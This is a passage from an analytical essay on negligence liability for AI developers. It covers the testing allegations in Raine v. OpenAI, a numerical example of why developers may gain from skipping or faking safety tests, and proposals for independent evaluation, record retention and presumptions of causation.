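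A court can sometimes get better evidence about a model than about a drowning. If the developer has kept the old model's weights and safeguards, an expert could run the missing test after the injury and see whether it finds the problem. The expert would have to use a test that a reasonable developer might have chosen at the time, because anyone who knows how the victim was hurt can write a scenario that reproduces the harm.

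### The testing claims in *Raine*

These questions are already before a court in *Raine v. OpenAI*, because the family alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week before launching GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. Ramakrishnan lists several later complaints that repeat the claim that OpenAI cut the evaluation short. First County Bank's complaint also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that the testing had been cut short. No court has found any of this to be true.

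In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, citing state-of-the-art tests on users' mental health and a published scorecard of the results. It says it built in safeguards and kept testing and updating the model after release. OpenAI also alleges that Adam Raine had a pre-existing mental illness, which bears on causation.

The answer makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that the danger was unforeseeable, because a company that tests for harm to users' mental health has plainly considered that danger. The family would still have to show that a week of testing was too short, that more time would have revealed how the model behaved in conversations like his, and that OpenAI would then have changed or delayed the model. If the planned tests used only short exchanges, running them for months longer might still have missed a problem that builds up over a long relationship.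 OpenAI could argue this to dispute causation, but doing so would undermine the claim that its testing was thorough.

The family's lawyers have a reason to pursue the testing claim even if they can win without it, because evidence of recklessness can lead to punitive damages. They will need internal plans, emails and test results to prove recklessness.

### When it pays not to look

Rane's paradox is that the people best able to discover AI dangers have the least incentive to do so. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a particular hazard. If the developer releases a model with the hazard, the harm to society will be $400 million, but courts will award only $100 million, because some victims never sue and others have losses that tort law does not cover. A reliable test for the hazard costs $2 million, and fixing the hazard costs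 $150 million.

If the developer does not test, it expects to pay

10% × $100 million = $10 million

If it tests and fixes whatever it finds, it expects to pay

$2 million + (10% × $150 million) = $17 million

The developer saves $7 million by not testing. Society would be better off with the test, since the expected harm without it is $40 million. The developer could also test and release the model despite a bad result, at an expected cost of $12 million, but knowingly releasing a dangerous model could expose it to punitive damages.

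By Learned Hand's formula, skipping this test is careless. In the 10% of cases where the hazard exists, the test lets the developer avoid $400 million in harm by spending $150 million. Its expected benefit is therefore $25 million, and it costs $2 million. But a court may never learn these figures, because they would have come from the developer.

Ramakrishnan points out that the problem extends to how a developer releases its model. A developer that keeps the weights private has logs that can show whether a criminal used its model in an attack. If the developer posts the weights online, victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Posting the weights is riskier, but it can therefore make the developer less likely to be held liable, though under negligence the choice to post them may count against it.

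Real companies have other reasons to test, including their reputation and their employees' consciences, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would be hard to explain from these numbers alone. But wilful ignorance occurs in dangerous industries. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster. Japan had a nuclear regulator at the time, so requiring safety procedures doesn't guarantee that companies will look for dangers they would prefer not to find.

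### Making ignorance more expensive

Ramakrishnan's proposed extra damages for developers that fail to investigate would address the incentive. In the example, suppose courts awarded $300 million instead of $100 million when the developer had not tested. Not testing would then cost an expected $30 million, while testing would still cost $17 million. Any award above $170 million would make testing less expensive than not testing.

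However, the penalty works only if victims can prove causation often enough. If they could prove their case only half the time, the expected cost of not testing would fall to $15 million, and the developer would again prefer not to test. The penalty also gives the developer a reason to spend $2 million on a test designed to find nothing, if a court would accept that test as a genuine investigation.

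| What the developer does | Expected cost with ordinary damages | Expected cost with $300 million for untested release |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | $10 million | $30 million |
| Runs a good test and fixes the hazard | $17 million | $17 million |
| Runs a test that finds nothing | $12 million | $12 million |

A penalty for not testing can make a useless test the cheapest option, which leaves the public no safer. The penalty therefore works only if someone can tell a good test from a bad one.

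That is the best argument for independent evaluators. Rane would let a developer rebut the presumption of unpredictability with tests that outsiders run on a representative sample of real uses, with data and code that other people can check. If the data or code involved trade secrets or national security, only trusted outsiders would see them. A company would need a new review to put the model to a new use. These requirements would make it much harder to pass off a sham test as a real one. For a general-purpose model, though, nobody can assemble a representative sample of uses before people have used it, so the evaluators would have to start with records from earlier models and keep testing after release.

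Rane also proposes a presumption against using AI wherever its decisions could seriously harm people. That may suit a tool that decides who receives medical aid, but it is hard to apply to a chatbot that might discuss both recipes and suicidal thoughts. Rane's claim that the makers of the main closed models publish no behavioural tests is too strong, since OpenAI's defence in *Raine* relies partly on a published scorecard. The better complaint is that outsiders often cannot check what the companies publish.

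Missing records call for a different rule. Rane describes *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system. Tesla long maintained that it did not have the data needed to explain the crash, until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it. The plaintiffs won a $329 million verdict. Most victims could not pay for such an investigation. If courts could hold missing records against a developer, as the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would allow, developers would have a reason to keep their records.

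By itself, however, such a rule penalises developers that lose their test results but not those that never ran the tests. The law would also have to specify which tests developers must run and which records they must keep. Kierans and colleagues explain that aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires documentation throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it. They argue that this has helped innovation by making liability less uncertain. For AI agents, Yao would require logs detailed enough to show where the agent departed from its instructions. Such logs would help users prove their claims, but they would also store a lot of private conversation.

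A presumption of causation could fill the remaining gap. If a developer skipped a legally required test and someone then suffered the kind of harm it was meant to detect, the court would presume that running the test would have prevented the harm. The developer could rebut this by having an independent expert run the test on the preserved model. If the test found nothing, the developer would have good evidence that skipping it made no difference, and the victim would have to base the claim on the lack of another precaution, such as monitoring after release.
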